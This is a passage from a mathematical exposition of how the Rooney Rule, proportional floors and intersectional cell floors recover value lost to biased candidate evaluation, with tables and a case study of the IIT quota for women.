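These conditions are demanding. Even with groups of equal size and θ = 2, the committee must undervalue affected candidates by almost half before reserving one of two places increases the total true value of those selected. If there are only three affected candidates for every ten others, it must undervalue them by nearly 90 per cent. An employer would also need to estimate β, which it can do from past hires only under strong assumptions.

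How much the rule helps or hurts also matters. For equal groups, two finalists and θ = 2, the same formulas give the share of the best possible value that the shortlist loses. The last column assumes that the scores are accurate and the gap is real, so the ranking without the rule would lose nothing.

| β (or size of the real gap) | Biased scores, no rule | Biased scores, with the rule | Real gap, with the rule |
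|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.75 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 4.4% | 10.2% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 5.4% | 19.1% |
| limit of 0 | 29.3% | 5.7% | 33.3% |

The rule helps most when bias is strong enough to exclude a group almost entirely. It caps the loss from measurement bias at about 6 per cent, however strong the bias, and recovers most of the value that near-total bias destroys. When bias marks the affected group down by half, the rule recovers less than a percentage point. If there is neither bias nor a real gap between the groups, the rule loses 2.9 per cent, because the two best candidates sometimes both come from the group without the reserved place.

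If the gap in scores is real, the rule loses a lot of value. Suppose a committee's scores for one group are half as high as for the other. The rule would gain 0.8 points of value if the scores are biased and lose 10.2 if they are accurate. On this measure alone, the committee would have to be over 90 per cent sure of the bias before adopting the rule. With scores a quarter as high, the rule would gain 8.8 points or lose 19.1, so the committee would have to be about 70 per cent sure.

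### Longer shortlists

Reserving one place becomes easier to justify as the shortlist grows. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the rule raises expected value with k finalists, it also does so with k + 1, for the same r, β and θ. The last finalist on a longer list is weaker, so the committee loses less by replacing them. Under total bias at θ = 2, the smallest r for which the rule raises expected value falls from 0.25 with two finalists to 0.14 with three and 0.10 with four.

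Partial bias follows the same pattern. With equal groups, θ = 2 and β = 0.6, the candidate the rule admits is worth on average 6 per cent less than the displaced finalist on a list of two, but 10 per cent more on a list of three. The proof covers only lists that are very short relative to the pool, up to about three finalists for 1,000 unaffected candidates when the bias is strong. The rule is also less likely to change a longer list, because an affected candidate is more likely to be on it already.

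### The chance that a changed decision is an improvement

A rule can raise the average and still make most of the shortlists it changes worse. The chance of an improvement follows from counting who is near the top. Each place on the biased shortlist goes to an unaffected candidate with probability 1/(1 + c). All k places do so with probability 1/(1 + c)^k, and only then does the rule change anything. In a ranking by true value, unaffected candidates would take all k places with probability 1/(1 + r)^k. Those are the pools in which the displaced finalist really was better. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance of a mistake, so

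$$\text{chance of improvement} = 1-\left(\frac{1+r\beta^{\theta}}{1+r}\right)^{k}$$

For equal groups, two finalists, θ = 2 and β = 0.5, a shortlist that the rule changes has a 61 per cent chance of being better. Under total bias this chance no longer depends on θ, and with two finalists it reaches one half only when r is at least 0.41. At θ = 2, the average gain is positive once r passes 0.25. Between these two values of r, the rule worsens most of the shortlists it changes but still raises their average value, because a few of the gains are very large.

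The opposite happens with equal groups, θ = 2 and β = 0.6. The rule then improves 54 per cent of the two-person shortlists it changes but lowers their average value. The bias limits the gains, because affected candidates worth more than y/β are already on the list, while an admitted candidate can be worth far less than y. An employer who judged the rule by counting good and bad exchanges could reach the wrong conclusion in either case.

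### How the distribution of talent changes the answer

Heavier tails favour the rule under total bias, but they do not always favour it. With r = 0.3, β = 0.1 and two finalists, the rule helps at θ = 2, because the admitted candidate is worth 1 per cent more on average than the displaced one. At θ = 1.5, where the tail is heavier, the admitted candidate is worth 2 per cent less and the rule hurts.

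This is because the most exceptional affected candidates are selected even without the rule, which also explains why moderate bias causes only a small loss at low θ (section 2). At θ = 1.5 an affected candidate is selected without the rule in fewer than 2 per cent of pools, but those pools account for 28 per cent of the best affected candidate's expected value. At θ = 2 such pools account for only 8 per cent. The rule can add nothing in these pools, and the candidates it admits in the others are much less impressive.

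When θ is large, the leading candidates are closer together, and the best of a small group is less likely to beat the second-best of a large one. For r = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the rule helps only when θ is between about 1.7 and 2.8, and the admitted candidate's average advantage never exceeds about 1 per cent. Above about θ = 3.1, no amount of bias makes the rule helpful for a group of this size. But the total-bias threshold never exceeds 0.37, so for any larger r the rule helps at every θ if the bias is strong enough.

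When true value has a maximum, Kleinberg and Raghavan get a more favourable but less precise result. With equal groups, two finalists and any bias that keeps affected candidates' scores below some level short of the maximum, the rule always raises expected value if the pool is large enough. As section 2 explained, such a bias all but excludes the affected group, so the rule in effect replaces the other group's second-best candidate with the affected group's best. The gain can be tiny. If values are uniform between 0 and 1 and each group has 100 members, the affected group's best candidate averages 0.99 and the other group's second-best averages 0.98. With unequal groups and uniform values, the same comparison favours the rule only if r is above about one half.

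### From the interview to the job

These results all measure a shortlist by the total value of its finalists, but a football team hires one head coach. If interviews revealed true value and the team hired the best finalist, the rule could never make the hire worse in this model, because the best unaffected candidate always stays on the list. With total bias, equal groups and θ = 2, the rule would raise the average value of the person hired by 41 per cent. If the committee instead applies the same markdown after the interview, the rule does not change who is hired, because the candidate it adds has the lowest score on the list. Apart from any effect on the committee's bias in later searches, the benefit to the employer depends largely on whether interviews correct the committee's first impressions.

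Coaches have complained that some interviews are a formality. Brian Flores, a former Miami Dolphins head coach, alleges that the New York Giants interviewed him after they had already chosen someone else. He sued the league and three teams for racial discrimination in 2022 and later added three more teams. Kaplan (2026) reported in *NFL, Brian Flores Fight Over Sealed League Diversity Documents* that the exchange of evidence is due to close by 8 January 2027. Three teams are still appealing over whether the case belongs in court or arbitration, according to the same report. More than 20 coaches described problems with the rule to Rhim, Kahler and Reid (2026) for *‘I don’t want to be the Rooney’*.

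Only three of the league's 32 teams had Black head coaches in the 2026 season (Herring, 2026, *Here Are All The Black NFL Head Coaches In 2026*). That number is consistent with the complaint that many interviews are a formality, but it is weak evidence about the rule's effect because nobody knows whom the teams would have hired without the rule.

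## Proportional floors and why they can recover the loss

A *proportional floor* reserves a share of places equal to the affected group's share of the pool. If the group makes up 40 per cent of applicants to an institution with 100 places, it gets at least 40 of them. The institution would gain little by reserving only one. The selector gives the reserved places to the group's highest-scoring candidates, then fills the rest with the highest-scoring candidates left, from any group.

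Kleinberg and Raghavan had left open how well a rule that reserves several places would work. Celis and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, a proportional floor recovers almost all of the value lost to bias, even if the institution doesn't know how strong the bias is.

### The argument

The case for a proportional floor has five premises:

1. Both groups have the same distribution of true value.
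2. The bias preserves the order of candidates within each group.
3. The selector does not correct the scores for bias.
4. The pool and the number of places are large.
5. The value of a selection is the sum of the values of the people in it.

Suppose there are places for a tenth of the pool. If true value has the same distribution in both groups, the cutoff for the best tenth of the whole pool is also the cutoff for the best tenth of each group, apart from chance differences. With many places, those differences are relatively small. So the affected group's share of the best selection is close to its share of the pool, and the institution knows how many people to take from each group.

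The selector also has to know which people to take. The scores rank the members of each group correctly, so the highest-scoring tenth of the affected candidates are the best tenth. Because total value is a sum, the best choice within one group doesn't depend on whom the selector takes from the other. Taking the right number from the top of each group therefore gives nearly the best possible selection.

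This reasoning does not depend on the bias factor β. Under the floor, a committee that halves the affected group's scores selects the same people as one that divides them by ten. Celis and colleagues add that evaluators who deliberately give one group very low scores would defeat any attempt to rescale those scores, but a floor still works if the evaluators rank the group's members correctly.

In the earlier example with 1,000 people, 500 places, equal groups and β = 0.5, the biased selector took 167 affected candidates and lost 3.7 per cent of the true value. A floor of 250 affected candidates makes the selector take the top half of each group, which is everyone worth more than 0.5, and the loss disappears. The same floor works for power-law talent. With θ = 2, it recovers the 5.1 per cent lost at β = 0.5 and the 29.3 per cent lost when bias excludes the affected group completely.

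The first three premises can all fail in practice. Noisy scores disturb the order within a group, and if the selector has already corrected the scores, the floor has nothing to recover. The most serious failure would be a real gap in true value between the groups. If the affected group's true values in the power-law example are half as high, the floor loses 5.1 per cent instead of recovering it.

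### Floors that are too low or too high

An institution may set its floor at the wrong level, perhaps because it misjudges who is in the pool. Write α for the share of places that the affected group ends up with. For uniform values between 0 and 1, the method that gave the loss from bias now gives

$$\text{loss} = \frac{s\,(\alpha-b)^2}{a\,b\,(2-s)}$$

and for a power law

$$\text{utility ratio} = b^{1/\theta}\,\alpha^{1-1/\theta}+a^{1/\theta}\,(1-\alpha)^{1-1/\theta}$$

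The table applies these formulas to a large pool with a selection rate of 10 per cent and a tail exponent of 2.

| Affected group's share of places | Half the pool, uniform | Half the pool, power law | Quarter of the pool, uniform | Quarter of the pool, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3% | 29.3% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| 12.5% | 3.0% | 8.9% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 25% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 37.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
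| 50% | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 3.4% |

If bias would otherwise exclude the group, a floor at half the proportional level removes three quarters of the loss when talent is uniformly distributed and about nine tenths when it follows a power law. The first reserved places recover the most value because they go to the group's best members. A cautious institution that sets its floor somewhat below the proportional level therefore loses little value.

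A low floor can also have no effect. With equal groups, θ = 2 and β = 0.5, affected candidates already get 20 per cent of the places, so a floor of 12.5 per cent changes nothing.

Setting the floor too high also loses value. For uniform values the loss is symmetrical, so giving half the places to a quarter of the pool loses exactly as much as giving that quarter none. If there is no bias and no real gap, the group gets its proportional share of places anyway when the pool is large, and only a floor above that share loses a noticeable amount.

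### Floors at every depth of a ranking

Many selectors produce a ranked list, not just a set of people. A recruiter who searches a database looks hardest at the first few names, so they may overlook a good candidate in 90th place. Researchers represent this with *position discounts*, weights that get smaller further down the list. The value of a ranking is then the sum of each person's true value multiplied by the weight of their position.

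A common weight for position j is 1/log₂(j + 1), which gives 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43 for the first four positions. The total under these weights is called discounted cumulative gain. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (2026) interprets a candidate's weighted relevance as the probability that a user interacts with that candidate. Selecting an unordered set is the special case in which every weight equals 1.

With these weights, the biased ranking of the ten candidates in the first section is worth 222.3 and the best ranking 234.2, a loss of 5.1 per cent. If the employer reserves two of the four places for affected candidates but still ranks the four by their biased scores, it selects the best four people. But candidate 1, the best of all, is third and candidate 3 is fourth, so the ranking still loses 1.4 per cent.

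The remedy is to set cumulative floors for the top one, the top two, the top three and so on. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (2025) points out that a rule checking each short stretch of the list separately instead can leave a group out of the upper part altogether.

Celis and colleagues prove three results about such floors. The first is that for any true values and any strength of bias, as long as β is strictly between 0 and 1, some set of floors recovers the best ranking. The floor at each depth is the number of affected candidates the best ranking has placed by that depth. In the ten-candidate pool, these floors are 1, 1, 2 and 2. They force candidate 1 into first place and candidate 3 into third, leaving second place to candidate 2 and fourth to candidate 4, which is the best ranking.

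This result can't be applied directly, because counting the affected candidates in the best ranking requires already knowing that ranking. Celis and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions, the right floors must depend on the true values.

Their second result removes that difficulty by assuming that both groups draw their true values from the same continuous distribution. On average, the top k places of the best ranking then contain bk affected candidates, for every depth k up to the size of the smaller group. With m_a unaffected and m_b affected candidates in the pool, the average position of the ℓ-th best affected candidate is

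$$\ell\left(1+\frac{m_a}{m_b+1}\right)$$

So if 250 of 1,000 candidates belong to the affected group, they hold about every fourth place in the ranking by true value. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter, because we could draw and sort all the true values first, then assign people to groups at random.

The count also stays close to its average. The chance that the top k places contain at least δ fewer affected candidates than expected is at most

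$$e^{-2(\delta^2-1)/k}$$

By this formula, the probability of a shortfall of 15 or more in the top 100 is at most about 1 per cent. For two groups of 500, the true probability is closer to 0.1 per cent.

The third result combines the two. If true values are uniform and each group has at least as many members as there are places, the expected value of a ranking with proportional floors at every depth approaches the best possible value as the number of places grows. For discounted cumulative gain, the shortfall as a fraction of the best possible value provably shrinks at least roughly as fast as one over the square root of the number of places.

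The guarantee does not cover weights that are too concentrated at the top. With weights of 1/j, another common choice, the first of 100 positions carries about a fifth of the total weight, compared with about a twentieth under the logarithmic weights. A large part of the ranking's value then depends on one person, so having predictable group shares over 100 places no longer helps much.

### Simulations with exam scores and citations

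Celis and colleagues also tested floors in the simulations described in section 2, which ranked the top 100 of 1,000 candidates. For the entrance exam of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), they treated the scores as true values, as if a biased interviewer were reading the results, and used logarithmic position weights. Women, the affected group, made up a half, a third or a quarter of the pool. The simulations used bias factors of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 (no bias), and floors from zero to half of the places at every depth. They averaged each result over 5,000 pools.

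When there was bias, a well-chosen floor brought the ranking's value close to the best possible. Floors up to the group's share of the pool raised value, and roughly proportional floors raised it most. With no imposed bias, floors had little effect on value unless they were very strong. Both patterns match the table above, in which small errors in the floor reduce value slightly and large ones reduce it much more. Results were similar without the position weights.

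The fitted distributions for men and women were similar, but men averaged 30.8 points and women 21.2, and men's scores were more spread out. The simulated groups therefore had a modest real gap, and floors still helped when the imposed bias was large. This is evidence that the argument holds even when its first premise is slightly violated.

The citation data were a harder test, because citation counts have no fixed maximum. Celis and colleagues inferred researchers' sex from their first names, keeping only names that belong to one sex more than 90 per cent of the time, which left 3.9 million women and 5.1 million men. They fitted a log-normal distribution, which has a heavy upper tail, and repeated the experiment without position weights. The results were again similar, even though their proof of near-optimal value covers only uniformly distributed talent.

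All of these simulations used exact scaling, which guarantees the correct order within each group, so we cannot infer from them how floors perform when evaluators also make random errors.

### Extra places for women at the Indian Institutes of Technology

Celis and colleagues also considered that the exam itself may underestimate women. In 2011, women made up 23 per cent of exam takers but fewer than 10 per cent of those admitted. From 2018 the IITs added places reserved for women to each engineering programme. The target was 14 per cent women in 2018, 17 per cent in 2019 and 20 per cent from 2020 on, according to The Life of Science's *Seven years later* (2025).

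The number of extra places x depends on the programme's existing capacity C and the number of women it usually admits, n. For the first target,

$$n+x=0.14\,(C+x)$$

A programme with 100 places and 8 women needed 7 more places for women, which gave it 15 women among 107 students. Women fill the reserved places before they compete for the rest, so the scheme is meant to leave men's chances unchanged.

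Women's share of new students rose quickly, from 8.7 per cent to about 16 per cent, while the number of men did not fall (Gupta, 2025, *Fixing the Leaky Pipeline*). The share has since levelled off at about 20 per cent, even as total places grew from 16,053 in 2020 to 18,168 in 2025 (Madhyamam, 2025).

To compare this scheme with a floor, Celis and colleagues simulated the admission of 10,000 students. They assumed that a woman's true value was higher than her score and corrected it by

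$$\text{true value}=1.076\,(\text{score}+105)-105$$

The lowest possible score was −105, so the formula multiplies each woman's distance from that minimum by 1.076. Celis and colleagues chose this factor because it gives women and men the same average. A woman who scored 170, roughly the mark needed for admission, counted as 191.

Without a floor, women would have received about 10 per cent of the places. Floors between 11 and 19.4 per cent raised the average true value of those admitted, and a floor of 15 per cent raised it most. A proportional floor would have been about 25 per cent, well above the range that helped.

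The reason is probably the spread of the scores. The correction equalizes the averages, but women's corrected scores still have a standard deviation of about 42, against 52 for men. Fewer women than men therefore have the very high scores that an institution admitting about one candidate in 40 seeks. This gap can be real even when the averages are equal, and a selective institution should take it into account.

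The extra-places scheme did worse in the simulation. Any target above 10 per cent lowered the average true value of the students admitted, and a floor that admitted the same total number did better. Neither result is a strong argument against the scheme. An additional student can lower the average and still add to the total, and Celis and colleagues note that the scheme's designers weren't trying to maximize the average. They attribute the floor's advantage to the order of the list, since the scheme may put all the additional women at the end. Order matters for a search page but much less for a university, where everyone admitted gets a place.

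This exercise depends on the assumed correction, which has some outside support. The Wire reports that as of 2012, before the scheme, women at IIT Delhi had a median grade nearly one point above men's. The Life of Science reports that after the scheme began, women who entered with lower exam ranks than their male classmates graduated with similar grades. The article cites an IIT Delhi research project that its writers work on. Both findings are consistent with an exam that understates women's ability, but they don't establish the size of the correction, and comparing grades can mislead if men and women choose different courses.

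Gupta found that the scheme also raised women's share of exam takers by about a tenth, or roughly four more women for each place added. The simulation holds the applicant pool fixed, so it leaves out any value these new applicants bring.

### Small pools

With few places, the best selection often departs from proportional shares by chance, and a floor then forces the selector to replace some better candidates with worse ones. The table shows the average loss for two equal groups when the selector takes a fifth of the pool. The figures are for the strongest possible bias, where every unaffected candidate outranks every affected one, so the floor splits the places evenly.

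| Pool | Places | Uniform, no floor | Uniform, with floor | Power law (θ = 2), no floor | Power law (θ = 2), with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 13.2% | 3.5% | 28.4% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 20 | 11.4% | 0.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 11.1% | 0.04% | 29.3% | 0.05% |

When bias is this strong, the floor recovers most of the loss even with only ten candidates. The remaining loss is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the pool, and it is negligible once there are 20 places.

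When bias is weak, a floor can lower expected value in a small pool. In the pool of ten with uniform values, reserving one of the two places raises expected value only if β is below about 0.79. An employer that thinks its interviewers mark a group down by 10 per cent would do better with no floor, if it cares only about expected value. In the pool of 1,000, the floor helps even when the markdown is only 5 per cent, because that markdown loses about 0.12 per cent and the floor loses at most 0.04 per cent.

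When talent is heavy-tailed, a proportional floor needs more than a few places, as well as a large pool, to recover nearly all the loss. With two places and equal groups, the floor is the same as the Rooney Rule, which still loses 5.7 per cent at θ = 2 under the strongest bias. With 20 places in a very large pool, the loss is about 0.6 per cent. If talent is uniform, a large pool is enough even with few places.

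Rounding also matters in small selections. In the ten-candidate pool, 40 per cent of four places is 1.6. Rounding down reserves one place, which changes nothing because candidate 1 gets in anyway. Rounding up reserves two and produces the best four. If the employer rounds up at every depth, the floors are 1, 1, 2 and 2, which happen to match the counts in the best ranking. In other pools, rounding down would work better. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* allows both, so either one or two members of the group can satisfy a 50 per cent requirement on three places. For a shortlist of three, the direction of rounding can matter more than the percentage in the policy.

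### When value is not a simple sum

A team of five excellent statisticians may be worth less than a team that also has a programmer. Each additional statistician adds less value than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns, so adding up individual values overstates what the team is worth.

Diminishing returns can make a floor pick the wrong person even when the bias preserves the order of every skill within the group. Suppose a team's value is the square root of its total statistics skill plus the square root of its total programming skill. The team already has an unaffected statistician with 100 points of skill and has reserved its second place for an affected candidate. One candidate is a statistician with 100 points, who would add 4.1 to the team's value, and the other is a programmer with 9 points, who would add 3.

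With β = 0.25, the selector sees a statistician with 25 points, who seems to add only 1.2, and a programmer with 2.25 points, who seems to add 1.5. It picks the programmer, so the team loses 8 per cent of its potential value. The bias scales both candidates' skills by the same factor but their contributions by different factors, because contributions also depend on who is already on the team.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2023), in *Maximizing Submodular Functions for Recommendation in the Presence of Biases*, study value with diminishing returns, which mathematicians call "submodular". They prove that for any fixed limits on the groups' shares, including proportional ones, there is a case in which the selection almost certainly has less than 1 per cent, or any other chosen fraction, of the best possible value. These are worst cases, and in the one for proportional limits almost everyone belongs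 to the affected group. An ordinary employer shouldn't expect losses that large, but it can't rely on the proof for simple sums either.

They also offer a repair for cases where each candidate contributes to only one category, such as a speciality or a music genre, and the selector knows of one group whose scores are unbiased. Their algorithm uses the unbiased group to estimate how many places each category should have, then applies proportional representation within each category. With enough places, it comes close to the best value. The main practical lesson is to set floors by speciality when specialities complement one another, as the Indian scheme does with its targets for each engineering programme.

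In simulations that chose 50 songs from 250, selections that ignored strong bias lost up to 15 per cent of the best value, while the algorithm kept more than 95 per cent. Its gains were smaller on real film data. Mehrotra and Vishnoi used genres such as war and action, in which a database gave films with male leads relevance scores at least twice as high on average as other films, although users rated the two groups within 6 per cent of each other. They treated the user ratings as true quality. The algorithm beat both an unconstrained selection and a proportional one by at least 3 per cent for 14 of 31 combinations of genres. It made little difference for 13 and did up to 2 per cent worse than the unconstrained selection for the other four.

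Committees often have no numerical scores at all, only each member's ranking of the candidates. Boehmer, Celis and colleagues (2023), in *Subset Selection Based On Multiple Rankings in the Presence of Bias*, studied floors in this setting for several ways of combining the rankings:

- The *Borda count* gives a candidate points for every position in every ranking. With 50 candidates, first place earns 49 points, second place 48, and so on.
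- The *single non-transferable vote* counts only first places.
- The *Chamberlin–Courant rule* judges a selection by how highly each evaluator ranks the best person in it, so a second candidate who appeals to the same evaluators adds little.

Boehmer and colleagues prove that a suitable floor can recover nearly the best value under three measures of a selection's value. Only the first two are simple sums over the people selected, so a simple sum isn't strictly necessary. This result is compatible with the worst cases of Mehrotra and Vishnoi because Boehmer and colleagues assume that all evaluators draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, so no evaluator represents a separate need that the selection might neglect.

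The number of rankings required, however, grows only polynomially with the number of candidates under the Borda count but exponentially under the other two rules. In the main model, each evaluator multiplies a candidate's quality by a random number between 0 and 1, and then by β if the candidate is in the affected group. If β = 0.5, an affected candidate with 20 equally good unaffected rivals can come first only if all 20 rivals draw a number below one half, which happens in fewer than one ranking in a million. If only first places count, the evaluators will almost never name anyone from the affected group, so the selector has no information about which members should fill the places the floor reserves.

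The single non-transferable vote also fails this way. Its score is a simple sum, so diminishing returns cannot be the cause. Counting only first-place votes discards the order of the candidates within the affected group, and a floor depends on that order.

Boehmer and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations with 50 candidates, ten places and 25 to 100 rankings. They used a different kind of bias, which swaps affected candidates with unaffected ones ranked below them and can slightly disturb the order within a group. Floors still recovered more than 99 per cent of the best value under the Borda count, but as little as 75 per cent under the single non-transferable vote, where having more rankings helped. A committee that plans to use a floor should therefore ask its members to rank all the candidates, not just name a favourite.

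## Candidates who belong to several affected groups

A single proportional floor works because it fixes how many people to take from the affected group, and the selector can use the scores to choose which ones. But candidates often belong to more than one affected group. If an institution sets one floor for women and another for ethnic minorities, it hasn't fixed how many minority women, majority women or minority men it will take. The selector still uses biased scores to decide those numbers.

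Celis and colleagues extended the bias model to overlapping groups by multiplying the bias factors. If a committee scores women at 0.9 of their true value and minority candidates at 0.8, it scores minority women at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The two groups divide the pool into four *cells*: majority men, majority women, minority men and minority women.

Mehrotra and colleagues support multiplying the biases by citing the sociologist Deborah King's argument that such disadvantages compound. They also cite the Swedish fellowship study, in which women without a personal tie to the committee scored lower than women with a tie and men without one. The study is evidence that two biases can affect the same person, but only weak evidence that they multiply, because its regression added the two effects.

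### How the same people can meet both floors

Mehrotra and colleagues prove that separate floors for each group cannot recover all the lost value, however large the pool. They assume uniformly distributed true values, two bias factors below 1, cells that each hold more than some minimum share of the pool, and a selection rate that is not close to 0 or 1.

They also consider an extreme case in which 1,200 candidates, 300 in each cell, compete for 600 places, and both factors are equal and close to 0. Nearly all majority men then rank above everyone else, and nearly all minority women rank below everyone else. The table shows whom the committee selects under different rules.

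| Rule | Majority men | Majority women | Minority men | Minority women | Total true value | Utility ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floors | 300 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 375 | 5/6 |
| At least 300 women and 300 minority candidates | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 2/3 |
| At least 200 of each | 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 8/9 |
| At least 400 of each | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 8/9 |
| At least 150 from every cell | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 450 | 1 |

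The totals follow from three averages. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a whole cell averages 1/2, its top half averages 3/4 and its top third averages 5/6. The best selection is the top half of every cell, worth 600 × 3/4 = 450. Without floors, the committee takes all the majority men, worth 300 × 1/2 = 150, and the top halves of the two middle cells, worth 300 × 3/4 = 225. The ratio is 375/450, or 5/6. (If one bias were much stronger than the other, the committee would take the whole of one middle cell instead, and the ratio would be 2/3.)

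Women and minority candidates each make up half the pool, so proportional floors require 300 of each. The committee wants as many majority men as possible. Since a minority woman counts towards both floors, selecting 300 minority women satisfies both and leaves 300 places for majority men. This is worse than having no floors. Yet counting women and minority candidates separately would show each group with exactly half the places.

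The best separate floors require at least 400 women and 400 minority candidates, each a third of the pool. Admitting all 300 minority women leaves each floor 100 short, so the committee must add 100 majority women and 100 minority men, which leaves only 100 places for majority men. The total true value is 300 × 1/2 + 300 × 5/6 = 400, or 8/9 of the maximum. Floors of 200 give the same total, but the committee then admits every majority man instead of every minority woman.

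No other pair of floors does better. Suppose the committee has left out some majority men and some minority women, but has taken at least one majority woman and one minority man. It can replace that woman and that man with a majority man and a minority woman. Both floors still hold, because the numbers of women and of minority candidates stay the same. The total score rises, because the new majority man scores more than the other three combined. The committee can repeat this swap until one cell is entirely selected or entirely rejected. If it selects a whole cell, it does best to fill the other 300 places with the top third of everyone else, for a total true value of 150 + 250 = 400. If it rejects a whole cell, the best 600 of the remaining 900 have an average true value of 2/3, which also gives a total of 400.

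Mehrotra and colleagues conjecture that the best separate floors never do worse than 8/9 (about 0.889) when values are uniform. The same swapping argument shows that they can do worse if the cells differ in size. With 200 majority men, 200 minority women, 400 people in each middle cell and 468 places, no pair of separate floors gets above about 0.88.

### Moderate bias

Separate floors do much better when the bias is less extreme. In the same pool, proportional separate floors make the committee take one share x of majority men and of minority women, and a share 1 − x of the two middle cells. It increases x until another swap would no longer raise the total score, which happens when

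$$(1-x)(1+\beta_1\beta_2)=x(\beta_1+\beta_2)$$

The best x is one half. The distance from one half gives

$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{3}\left[\frac{(1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)}{(1+\beta_1)(1+\beta_2)}\right]^2$$

With factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the biased ranking loses 0.5 per cent of the true value without floors and about 0.001 per cent with them. The next table gives the losses when the two factors are equal.

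| Both bias factors | No floors | Proportional separate floors | Best separate floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.4% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 7.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 13.6% | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 15.2% | 14.9% | 6.4% |
| limit of 0 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 11.1% |

So the impossibility result is correct but matters little for an institution whose evaluators mark each group down by a quarter, or even by half. Proportional separate floors become harmful only when both factors are below about 0.1. The results in the last column are also hard to achieve in practice, because the best floor depends on the strength of the bias, falling from half the places towards a third as the bias gets stronger.

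Losses can be larger when talent is heavy-tailed. Suppose the four cells are equal in size, talent follows a power law with θ = 2 and the institution is very selective. With both factors at 0.5, the loss is 10 per cent without floors and 0.6 per cent with proportional separate floors. As the factors approach 0, those losses rise to 50 and 29 per cent. In that limit, even the best pair of separate floors would lose 13 per cent. It would require two thirds of the places for one group and one third for the other, and would shut out everyone who belongs only to the group with the smaller floor.

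### Why multiplication matters

The committee has an incentive to swap because the biases multiply. Consider four candidates at the cutoff, one from each cell, all with true value w. With bias factors β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.8, the majority man and the minority woman together score w + 0.72w = 1.72w, while the majority woman and the minority man score 1.7w. The first pair scores higher by (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)w = 0.02w, so the committee takes too many people from those two cells.

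If bias instead deducts 10 points from women, 20 from minority candidates and 30 from minority women, both pairs score 2w − 30 and the committee has no reason to swap. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that separate proportional floors then recover nearly all the value. As the first section explained, the available data do not distinguish scaling from fixed deductions very well, so nobody can say in general which case applies.

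The bias against minority women could also be milder or harsher than the product. If the committee scored them at 0.85, the square root of 0.72, the incentive to swap would grow to about 0.15w. At 0.52, the square of 0.72, the incentive would reverse, so the committee would meet the floors with majority women and minority men and take too few minority women. Mehrotra and colleagues extend their impossibility result to such cases, and to bell curves and power laws cut off at a maximum.

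Correcting scores separately for each group can work even where setting separate floors fails. In *Intersectionality*, Carvalho, Pradelski and Williams (2025) study an institution that adjusts scores by group and then admits everyone above a cutoff. They prove that separate adjustments for sex and race almost never give every combination of sex and race its proportional share of places, but they note an exception when the biases multiply. For example, if bias multiplies women's scores by 0.9 and minority candidates' scores by 0.8, it multiplies minority women's scores by 0.72, and dividing by 0.9 for sex and by 0.8 for race corrects their scores.

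Some evidence suggests that selectors use the same people to meet two requirements. Carvalho and colleagues cite research on political parties in Belgium and the Netherlands, where separate quotas for women and ethnic minorities led to more minority women than minority men being represented. The researchers attributed this to party leaders trying to satisfy both quotas. The research doesn't show that the parties lost any value.

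### A floor for every cell

Setting a floor for each cell solves this problem. Each person belongs to only one cell, so the committee cannot meet one cell's floor by selecting people from another, and the scores still rank people correctly within each cell. In the extreme case above, a floor of 150 for each cell recovers all the lost value.

Mehrotra and colleagues prove that such floors bring the utility ratio as close to 1 as desired, for any number of groups and any strength of bias. The theorem assumes that true values are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, that the bias preserves the order within each cell, and that the pool is large enough. These are much the same premises as for a single floor, with cells in place of groups. The selection rate must also stay above some fixed minimum.

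The floors depend only on the sizes of the cells. For a cell with a share c of the pool, n places, p affected groups and a tolerated loss of ε, the floor in the proof is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,c\,n+\frac{\varepsilon\,n}{2^{p}}$$

With 100 places, two groups and ε = 0.08, each cell gets 92 per cent of its proportional number plus two places. A cell with 5 per cent of the pool gets 6.6 places instead of 5, and one with 50 per cent gets 48. Small cells get more than their proportional number because the proof requires every cell to keep nearly all its value, and chance can easily put seven members of a 5 per cent cell in the true top 100. An institution that cares only about total value can usually set plain proportional floors, since a very small cell's losses have little effect on the total.

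Floors on cells are also easier to apply. Arnosti (2025), in *Algorithms for Affirmative Action*, explains that finding any selection that satisfies many overlapping minimum and maximum quotas is NP-complete, so computer scientists do not expect a method that is fast in every case. Institutions therefore use shortcuts. Israel's pre-military academies, for example, first go down their ranking accepting applicants who help fill an unmet minimum, then fill the remaining places. Arnosti warns that such shortcuts can miss a valid selection even when one exists. The difficulty disappears if every two categories either have no members in common or are nested one inside the other, and cells never have members in common.

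If the gap in scores is real, cell floors lose value, as any proportional floor does. In the pool of four equal cells, with half selected, if factors of 0.5 describe true differences in value, cell floors lose 6.5 per cent and proportional separate floors lose 6.2 per cent. If the same factors describe bias, cell floors recover the whole 7.8 per cent and separate floors recover all but 0.4. The choice between cell floors and separate floors therefore affects the result far less than whether the gap is real.

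### Small cells and missing data

Each additional cell gives chance another opportunity to make the best selection depart from proportional shares. For uniform talent, C cells and a pool of N, the average loss from proportional cell floors is roughly

$$\frac{(C-1)(1-s)}{(2-s)\,N}$$

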